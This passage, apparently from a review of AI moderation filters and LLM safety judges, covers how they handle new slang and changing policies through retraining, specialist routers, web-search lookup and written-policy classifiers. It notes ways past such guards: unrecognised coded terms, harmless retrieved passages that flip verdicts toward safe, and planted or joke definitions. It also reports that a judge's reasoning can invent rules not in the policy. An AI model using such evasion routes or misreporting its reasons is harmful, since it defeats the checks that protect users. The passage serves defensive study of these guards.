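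The threats were also much broader than slang. The classical Chinese requests come closest to coded language because they replace explicit terms with allusions and euphemisms. No round targeted a single word that had gained a new meaning, and the researchers didn't test whether a round would work with only a handful of real uses.

For comparison, Sangfor also tested the method from *AdaptiveGuard*, which makes a smaller update to the existing guard. *AdaptiveGuard* found that one guard could learn ten kinds of attack in sequence and still block the earlier ones. Sangfor gave the method the full set of generated examples for the four threats that triggered an update. Its F1 on those threats was between 86 and 95, lower than that of Sangfor's guard on all four.

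### One filter or several specialists

Developers can also leave the general filter unchanged and train a small specialist filter for the new problem, such as drug slang. Updating the specialist can't erase anything the general filter has learned. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests a system of this kind called RouteGuard. A router assigns each conversation to one or more of five specialists, or to none if the conversation seems safe. The specialists cover AI agents, cybersecurity, physical harm, nonviolent misconduct and social risks such as hate speech.

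The researchers compared RouteGuard with single filters they trained on the same data. They tested both on conversations from the training sources and on two collections they had held back. The table shows the highest score by any single filter on each measure. Category F1 measures how well a system identifies the kinds of harm in unsafe conversations.

| Test | Best single filter | RouteGuard, largest version |
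|---|---|---|
| Familiar sources: safe/unsafe accuracy | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| Familiar sources: category F1 | 71.8 | 72.2 |
| New sources: safe/unsafe accuracy | 84.8% | 87.1% |
| New sources: category F1 | 46.4 | 53.0 |

Specialists made almost no difference on familiar sources but helped more on new ones. They may therefore work better as language changes, although the new sources differed in origin, not in date.

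Mo and colleagues also added the five areas one at a time. For each new area, they trained a specialist, left the existing specialists unchanged and updated the router using a fifth of the data from all the areas. RouteGuard kept its ability to identify earlier categories better than single filters trained on one area after another. However, the router's update included old examples, which is a form of replay, so a fairer comparison would have given the single filters those examples too. The researchers acknowledge that their method relies on this data.

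Slang could also cause the router to misdirect messages. If it doesn't recognize "snow" as a possible drug term, it won't send the message to the drug specialist, even if the specialist would have flagged it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the router sends 70 percent of such messages to the specialist, which flags 95 percent of those it receives. Overall recall is then 0.70 × 0.95, or about 67 percent. Retraining the specialist to flag every such message it receives would raise recall only to 70 percent.

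An operator could avoid the problem by running the drug specialist on every message and flagging anything that either filter flags, but this would combine their false positives. If the general filter wrongly flags 200 of 10,000 harmless messages and the specialist flags 100, together they would wrongly flag 200 to 300, depending on how many both flag. Each additional specialist could add more false positives.

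A specialist filter makes the most sense when one kind of slang changes much faster than everything else the general filter detects. The operator could then update the specialist filter every week and retrain the general one less often.

### How much faster updates help

Sangfor's 16 to 24 hours start when staff confirm a threat, so they don't include the time it takes to notice one. Let D be the number of days from a term's first use until staff discover it, U the number of days needed to update the filter, and L the number of days the term stays useful to the people who use it. If the filter can't detect the term until the update, the share of the term's useful life without protection is

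unprotected share = min(1, (D + U) / L)

The minimum is there because the share can't exceed 100 percent, even if the update arrives after people have abandoned the term.

The values below are invented. In each row, the term stays useful for 60 days.

| Days to discover (D) | Days to update (U) | Unprotected share |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 10 | 40% |
| 14 | 1 | 25% |
| 7 | 1 | 13% |

Cutting the update from ten days to one lowers the unprotected share from 40 to 25 percent. Discovery takes 14 of the remaining 15 days, so finding the term a week earlier would help much more than making the update instant, which would lower the share only to 23 percent.

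The formula weights every day equally, but few people use a new term at first. If its use grew steadily from zero over the 60 days, the share of uses without protection would be the square of the share of days without protection, or 16 percent with a ten-day update and about 6 percent with a one-day update. However, a rarely used term is also harder to discover, so D could be longer.

L can also depend on the update. Suppose people evading the filter switch to another term five days after it catches the old one. Then L is D + U + 5. With a ten-day update, the term goes undetected for 24 of its 29 useful days, or 83 percent. With a one-day update, it goes undetected for 15 of 20, or 75 percent. Faster retraining forces these people to change terms more often, but most of their messages still get through.

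Many people who use coded language have no reason to switch words. If young people use a new word for suicide for three years, an update delay of 24 days leaves about 2 percent of that time unprotected, and a delay of 15 days leaves about 1 percent. Even a slow update would cover most of the time the word is in use, provided somebody notices the word and the updated filter can still recognize harmless uses.

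## Looking up meanings and changing written rules without retraining

An operator can also leave a filter as it is and give it new information along with each message. Suppose a school's chat service receives the message "who's bringing the alky tonight?" The operator could supply a definition, that "alky" means alcohol, or a rule, that students may not arrange to drink. Given only the rule, the filter might misread "alky" as somebody's nickname. The definition would prevent that mistake, but the filter would still need the rule as a basis for flagging the message.

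Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, use the same invented word to separate these two kinds of information. They correspond to the two factors in the earlier formula for the probability that a text is harmful, if we now let the policy h change over time too:

p_t(y = 1 | x) = Σ_m h_t(m) · p_t(m | x)

When language changes, a definition helps by improving the filter's estimate of p_t(m | x), what people mean by the text. The definition only adds a possible meaning, so the filter still needs the rest of the message to choose between meanings. When the policy changes, a new rule helps by changing h_t(m), which meanings the operator prohibits.

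Operators can put rules and definitions in one document, such as a rule against selling drugs followed by a list of current slang. Testing them separately is still worthwhile, because a model may use the definitions well but fail to follow a changed rule.

### How SeTox looks up words

*New Terms, New Toxicity* presents SeTox, a language model that can search Google before classifying a Chinese sentence as toxic or non-toxic. The researchers first compiled 974 terms that look harmless but have a toxic meaning, taking candidates from online meme encyclopedias, earlier datasets and comments on the social network Weibo. For example, "Android" can be an insult for people seen as low-status, and "open the box" can mean exposing someone's private information.

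To exclude meanings that only a few people use, they required evidence of public consensus. They gave Qwen3-Max, a large model from Alibaba, the top nine Google results for each candidate and had it classify the term as harmless or as belonging to one of five categories: derogatory attacks, sensitive topics, immoral behavior, adult content and illegal activities. A term qualified if a toxic meaning appeared on the first page of results. Annotators then checked the entries in two rounds.

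The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model whose knowledge ends in October 2023, on 1,595 sentences. Of these, 484 used toxic terms from the lexicon, 511 used harmless neologisms such as "yyds" ("forever the best"), and 600 were ordinary sentences, half of them toxic. Each example with a neologism included a search for the term, the results and an explanation of the verdict. The ordinary examples had no search. The model learned when to search from these examples, not from a fixed word list or threshold.

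The main test had 624 other sentences with neologisms, 490 toxic and 134 safe. The researchers also asked the original Qwen2.5-7B to explain each term. A term counted as known if annotators judged that the model's explanation captured the new meaning. The table shows the percentage of toxic sentences that each system detected.

| System | All toxic sentences | Known terms | Unknown terms |
|---|---|---|---|
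| Baidu moderation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Perspective API | 5.92 | 6.30 | 5.50 |
| Tencent moderation | 16.53 | 16.92 | 16.10 |
| Alibaba Cloud, comments | 21.22 | 20.47 | 22.03 |
| Alibaba Cloud, user-generated content | 26.32 | 29.13 | 23.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.10 | 71.25 | 52.44 |
| SeTox trained without search | 87.63 | 90.71 | 85.19 |
| Gemini-3-flash-preview | 91.83 | 92.12 | 91.52 |
| SeTox | 92.86 | 91.73 | 94.07 |

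SeTox detected 455 of the toxic sentences and Gemini detected 450, a difference that could easily be chance. The result shows that a small model from 2024 with a search tool can match a much larger and newer one without it, which is useful to an operator who can't afford the larger model. It doesn't show how well Gemini would do with search.

The commercial services did far worse, but only partly because of the new vocabulary. The researchers also tested every system on 368 sentences without neologisms. The published scores imply that Perspective API detected about 43 percent of the toxic ones, so it was weak on ordinary Chinese insults too. Baidu's service flagged nothing in either test. Its settings may not have covered insults at all, in which case the results don't show how well it handles neologisms.

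### What the search contributed

Training without search raised detection from 62.10 to 87.63 percent. Search added another 5.23 points, about a sixth of the total improvement. It added only one point for known terms but nearly nine for unknown ones, as we would expect if it was filling gaps in the model's memory.

The version without search probably didn't succeed by memorizing the test terms. The 484 toxic sentences in training and the 490 in the test add up to 974, so the researchers seem to have used each term in only one of the two sets. But Qwen3-Max wrote the toxic sentences in both sets and was told to convey the toxic meaning only through the given term. The version without search may therefore have learned that an odd noun in such a sentence is usually an insult. It correctly flagged a sentence containing "deep-well ice", which sounds like the Chinese for "mentally ill", but explained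 the term as mocking emotionally detached people. Real posts are more varied, so such guessing might work less well on them, and search might matter more.

We calculate from the published accuracy that SeTox wrongly flagged only 2 of the 134 safe sentences, and Gemini wrongly flagged 4. With so few safe sentences, SeTox's actual false positive rate could plausibly be as high as 5 percent. If 2 percent of 10,000 posts were harmful, SeTox would detect about 186 of the 200 harmful posts and wrongly flag about 150 others at the measured rate, or about 500 at the higher rate. The researchers give an example in which SeTox correctly passed a harmless sentence about "Android", but they don't report how many safe sentences used a toxic term innocently, which are the ones most likely to cause false alarms.

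SeTox correctly interpreted "calcium tablets" as "gay films", because the two sound alike in Chinese, but judged the sentence safe. The researchers counted this as an error because distributing such films is illegal in China. Many operators elsewhere would prefer SeTox's answer. Looking up the term's meaning can't settle this, because the disagreement is about the rule.

### Whether search keeps pace

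The test of SeTox measures how well a model uses an explanation that already exists. The researchers used search results to choose the terms, so every toxic term in the lexicon had a toxic meaning on the first page of Google results, and SeTox then searched Google for the same terms. The test leaves out any term that nobody has yet explained in public, so it can't establish the researchers' claim that SeTox is a scalable way to track rapidly changing language.

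The test also doesn't separate terms by date. It counts a term as "unknown" if Qwen2.5-7B couldn't explain it, which could include old terms that were rare in the training data. The researchers describe one clear case of a term from after the cutoff, "spring mountain philosophy", which people took from a televised gala in February 2024 to mock schemers. The original model invented a meaning for it, while SeTox found the real one. For Korean neologisms, Kim and colleagues found that search narrowed the gap between older and newer words but didn't close it.

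We can compare search with retraining using the formula from the previous section, (D + U) / L. Search reduces the update time U almost to zero, but the discovery time D becomes the time until a public page explains the term. If the term's useful life L is 60 days and the first such page appears on day 30, search leaves half of that period unprotected, compared with 40 percent in the earlier example of retraining with a ten-day update. Search should work better for slang that spreads quickly and attracts explanations than for private codes used by a few dealers.

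Alloula and colleagues tested whether human-written explanations of new terms help models judge whether a prompt is safe. They collected 194 English prompts that used slang or referred to events from after July 2024, choosing prompts whose safety was unclear to anyone who didn't know the new term. Thirteen models judged each prompt with and without a short explanation from an annotator. The explanations raised F1 by 0.06 on average, or about 10 percent. With them, some weaker models performed about as well as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

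The gain is modest, given that the explanations were always correct and about the right term. Some of the models had probably learned a few of the terms in training, so a definition would add less. A second set had 779 prompts in four other languages, and about half of the prompts required local knowledge. Explanations gave no consistent benefit on this set, and Alloula and colleagues think most of the models already had that knowledge. Looking up every unusual word would therefore often be wasted effort.

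The SeTox researchers don't report how long a search takes or what it costs. If 3 percent of a million daily messages triggered a search, the system would make 30,000 searches a day. An operator could reduce that number by storing each result and reusing it for a day or two, since a popular new term will appear in many messages. Stored results would need expiry dates, as terms on a word list do.

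### Classifiers that take a written policy

Models such as gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025, take a policy and a text to judge. The model generates step-by-step reasoning about how the policy applies, then a verdict. A gaming forum could write a rule against discussing cheats and use it the same day. *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (OpenAI, 2026) offers ready-written policies on teenagers' safety that developers can give the same model as prompts.

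OpenAI recommends this approach for new harms, where policies have to change quickly and developers have few labeled examples. Its internal version, Safety Reasoner, lets staff change a policy faster than they could retrain a classifier. When the company launches a new model, it often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports results from a test in which the models had to apply several policies to each text at once. A model got credit only if it was right about every policy.

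| Model | Correct on every policy |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% |

These figures understate how accurately the models apply each individual policy. If there were five policies and the errors were independent, a model that was right 86 percent of the time on each would get all five right only 47 percent of the time. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies there were. The comparison with gpt-oss-120b is more informative, because it shows that training a model to apply policies helps considerably.

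OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate. It also warns that the model's reasoning can contain invented content, including rules that aren't in the policy. A reviewer therefore can't rely on the reasoning alone to learn why a message was blocked.

Another drawback is that safety reasoning can take a lot of computation, as much as 16 percent of OpenAI's total in some recent launches. To reduce this, the company uses small, fast classifiers to choose which texts Safety Reasoner examines in areas such as self-harm. New slang could mislead these classifiers, just as it could mislead a router between specialist filters, and the larger model might then never receive the message.

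Smaller models may ease the problem. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) describe a policy-following classifier with 9 billion parameters that runs on a single consumer graphics card. They trained it on contradictory examples so it would learn to interpret a policy instead of memorizing one. Across seven kinds of harm, it was at least as accurate as models about a hundred times larger.

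The best evidence from real posts comes from Bluesky, a social network that makes its posts and many of its moderation labels public. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labeled 4,000 posts by hand and gave several general models Bluesky's written policy. On 1,000 random posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, had an F1 of 0.60, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's own system. Only 2.7 percent of these posts were harmful, so both scores depend heavily on fewer than 30 harmful posts. Gemini found about two thirds of them, and Bluesky's system found about three posts.

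When the policy gave only a short description of each kind of harm, the models flagged far more posts than the human annotators did. Detailed rules about what each label covers and exempts roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25 percent. A one-line rule against a new slang term would therefore probably catch many innocent uses too.

Supplying past decisions as examples worked as well as supplying rules, with an F1 of 0.59 for Gemini, but took about three times as long and cost three times as much. Examples could still suit an operator who has a few clear cases of a new term but hasn't yet worked out a rule.

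We can estimate what this would require on a whole platform. Majumdar and colleagues collected 1.14 billion Bluesky posts from March to December 2025, or about 3.7 million a day. In their setup, the open model Gemma 4 processed 49 posts with images a minute under the full policy, so Bluesky would need about 50 copies running constantly to check every post. Gemini cost $49 for the 4,000 posts, and at that rate all of Bluesky's posts would cost about $45,000 a day. Posts without images should cost less, but most operators would still want a fast filter to choose which posts the model examines.

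### Whether a changed rule changes the verdict

A model can still judge by what it learned in training when it is given a written policy. In the Bluesky study, Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.14 on the random posts, compared with 0.44 for the general model Meta built it from, and it still scored lower when given the full policy. Training it on one fixed set of harms seems to have made it worse at applying any other set.

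Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, gave models unsafe texts and a list of rules, then removed only the rule that each text broke. The text was now allowed, so the verdict should have changed to safe. It did in 64 percent of cases for Qwen3-4B, a small general model, and in 82 percent when that model reasoned first, but in only 36 percent for DynaGuard-8B, a guard made for custom rules. When the researchers removed the whole list, all three models called nearly everything safe. The models evidently used the list, but often did not connect their verdict to a particular rule.

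Rearranging the rules, which shouldn't affect the verdicts, also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7 to 74.2 percent. An operator who adds a rule about a new term could therefore change verdicts on unrelated subjects. Li and colleagues were developing a competing guard, but any operator can easily repeat their test.

Changing how strict a policy is seems to work better. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had four small commercial models judge records of what AI agents had done. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32 to 71 percent of the verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe. But rewording the policy without changing its meaning changed up to 9.1 percent of verdicts, beyond the variation from rerunning the same prompt. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger model, rewording changed no more verdicts than rerunning did.

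Alloula and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion, because their judges mostly kept applying their original standard of safety when the supplied definition differed from it. The two studies may differ because a lenient policy still treats the same things as dangerous, only less so, while Alloula and colleagues also tested larger changes, such as declaring sexual content safe or treating even neutral information about a sensitive subject as unsafe. If so, a model should find it fairly easy to follow a rule that extends a familiar category to a new term, and harder to follow an exception that permits something it has learned to flag, such as a reclaimed slur.

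Developers can train for this directly. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a guard on pairs of examples in which the agent's actions stay the same but a rule change makes them acceptable in one and unacceptable in the other. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on their own test, AdaptiveSafety, and on DynaBench, which DynaGuard's developers made.

| Guard | AdaptiveSafety | DynaBench |
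|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B, fixed categories | 58.9 | 51.9 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 64.1 | 80.1 |
| AdaGuard-4B | 89.3 | 71.8 |

Qwen3Guard detected only about 2 percent of the violations on DynaBench, because most of the rules fell outside the categories it had learned. Each of the other two guards did much better on its own developers' test than on the other test, though neither test concerns slang. Some of what these two guards learned must be specific to the kinds of rules and texts in their training data, so operators should test a guard on their own rules before relying on it.

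A separate component can also correct a classifier's verdicts. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, add a small one that uses the classifier's internal representations to estimate which verdicts probably conflict with the operator's policy, and reverses them. It caught up to 81 percent of the unsafe content that the classifiers had missed. In a simulated deployment, it also repaired most episodes of drift without changing the classifier. It may be less useful when a familiar word gains a new meaning, if the classifier represents both uses alike.

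### When added text changes a correct verdict

Adding a definition should change some of a guard's verdicts, but adding other text should not. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of other text using retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and adds them to the user's question. The study added five harmless Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful requests. The requests were still as harmful as before, so a reliable guard would have given the same verdicts.

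Three versions of Llama Guard and two gpt-oss models changed their verdicts on an average of 10.9 percent of the requests. The rate ranged from about 3 percent for the most stable guard to 24 percent for Llama Guard 4. When the guards judged chatbots' replies, 8.4 percent of verdicts changed. Of the changed verdicts on requests, 72 percent went from right to wrong. In a hand-checked sample of 150 changed verdicts on replies, 64 percent did.

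The passages seem to have made the guards more likely to answer "safe". On 1,569 harmless requests that guards tend to flag by mistake, about 14 percent of verdicts changed, and two thirds of those changes were corrections. An encyclopedia's calm tone may make the text next to it look harmless. If so, a filter that looks up a drug term and retrieves a neutral article might become less likely to flag an offer to sell the drug.

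A single passage was enough to cause most of the changes, and even randomly chosen passages caused many. She and her colleagues tried telling the guards to ignore the retrieved text. This reduced the number of changed verdicts for most guards, but for four of the five, a larger share of the remaining changes on requests were for the worse than before. Having gpt-oss-120b reason longer reduced the rate by only 0.5 points on requests and 1.5 on replies.

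Alloula and colleagues, by contrast, found that irrelevant explanations did little harm. Their explanations were short, whereas each Wikipedia passage had at least 1,000 characters, and most of their judges were general models rather than guards. They also measured harm by F1, which can stay the same when verdicts change in both directions. It therefore seems safest to give a filter a one-sentence definition rather than the page it came from. Operators can check the effect by adding definitions of unrelated words to messages with known labels and counting how many verdicts change.

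### Unreliable pages and private searches

A search engine returns what people have published about a word, which may be wrong. Anyone can post a joke definition or claim that a rival group's slang is hateful, and a filter that relied on the claim would start flagging that group's ordinary posts. She and colleagues cite earlier research in which attackers planted documents in a retrieval system to steer a model toward unsafe output. SeTox's consensus test offers some protection because the model receives several results instead of one, but nine pages that copied the same mistake would look like a consensus.

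Search results also describe current usage. A page explaining that "camping" was code for abortion travel in 2022 would mislead a moderator reviewing a 2015 post that contains the word. Each definition therefore needs a date and should appear alongside the word's ordinary meaning, so that the model can choose between the two meanings.

Searches can also disclose what people write in private. SeTox sends Google only the term it selects, which reveals much less than the whole message. But it selected exactly the right term in only 74.68 percent of cases. In about 16 percent, it selected a longer phrase that contained the term, and in the remaining 9 percent it missed all or part of the term. This hardly matters for public posts. In a private conversation with a chat assistant, the extra words might include a classmate's name or a detail about someone's health, and even a correctly selected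 term could be a nickname that only a few people use.

An operator could avoid most of these problems by keeping its own glossary and having the model search that instead of the web. Staff could check each definition before adding it, and no query would leave the company. But the glossary would contain only terms that someone had already found.
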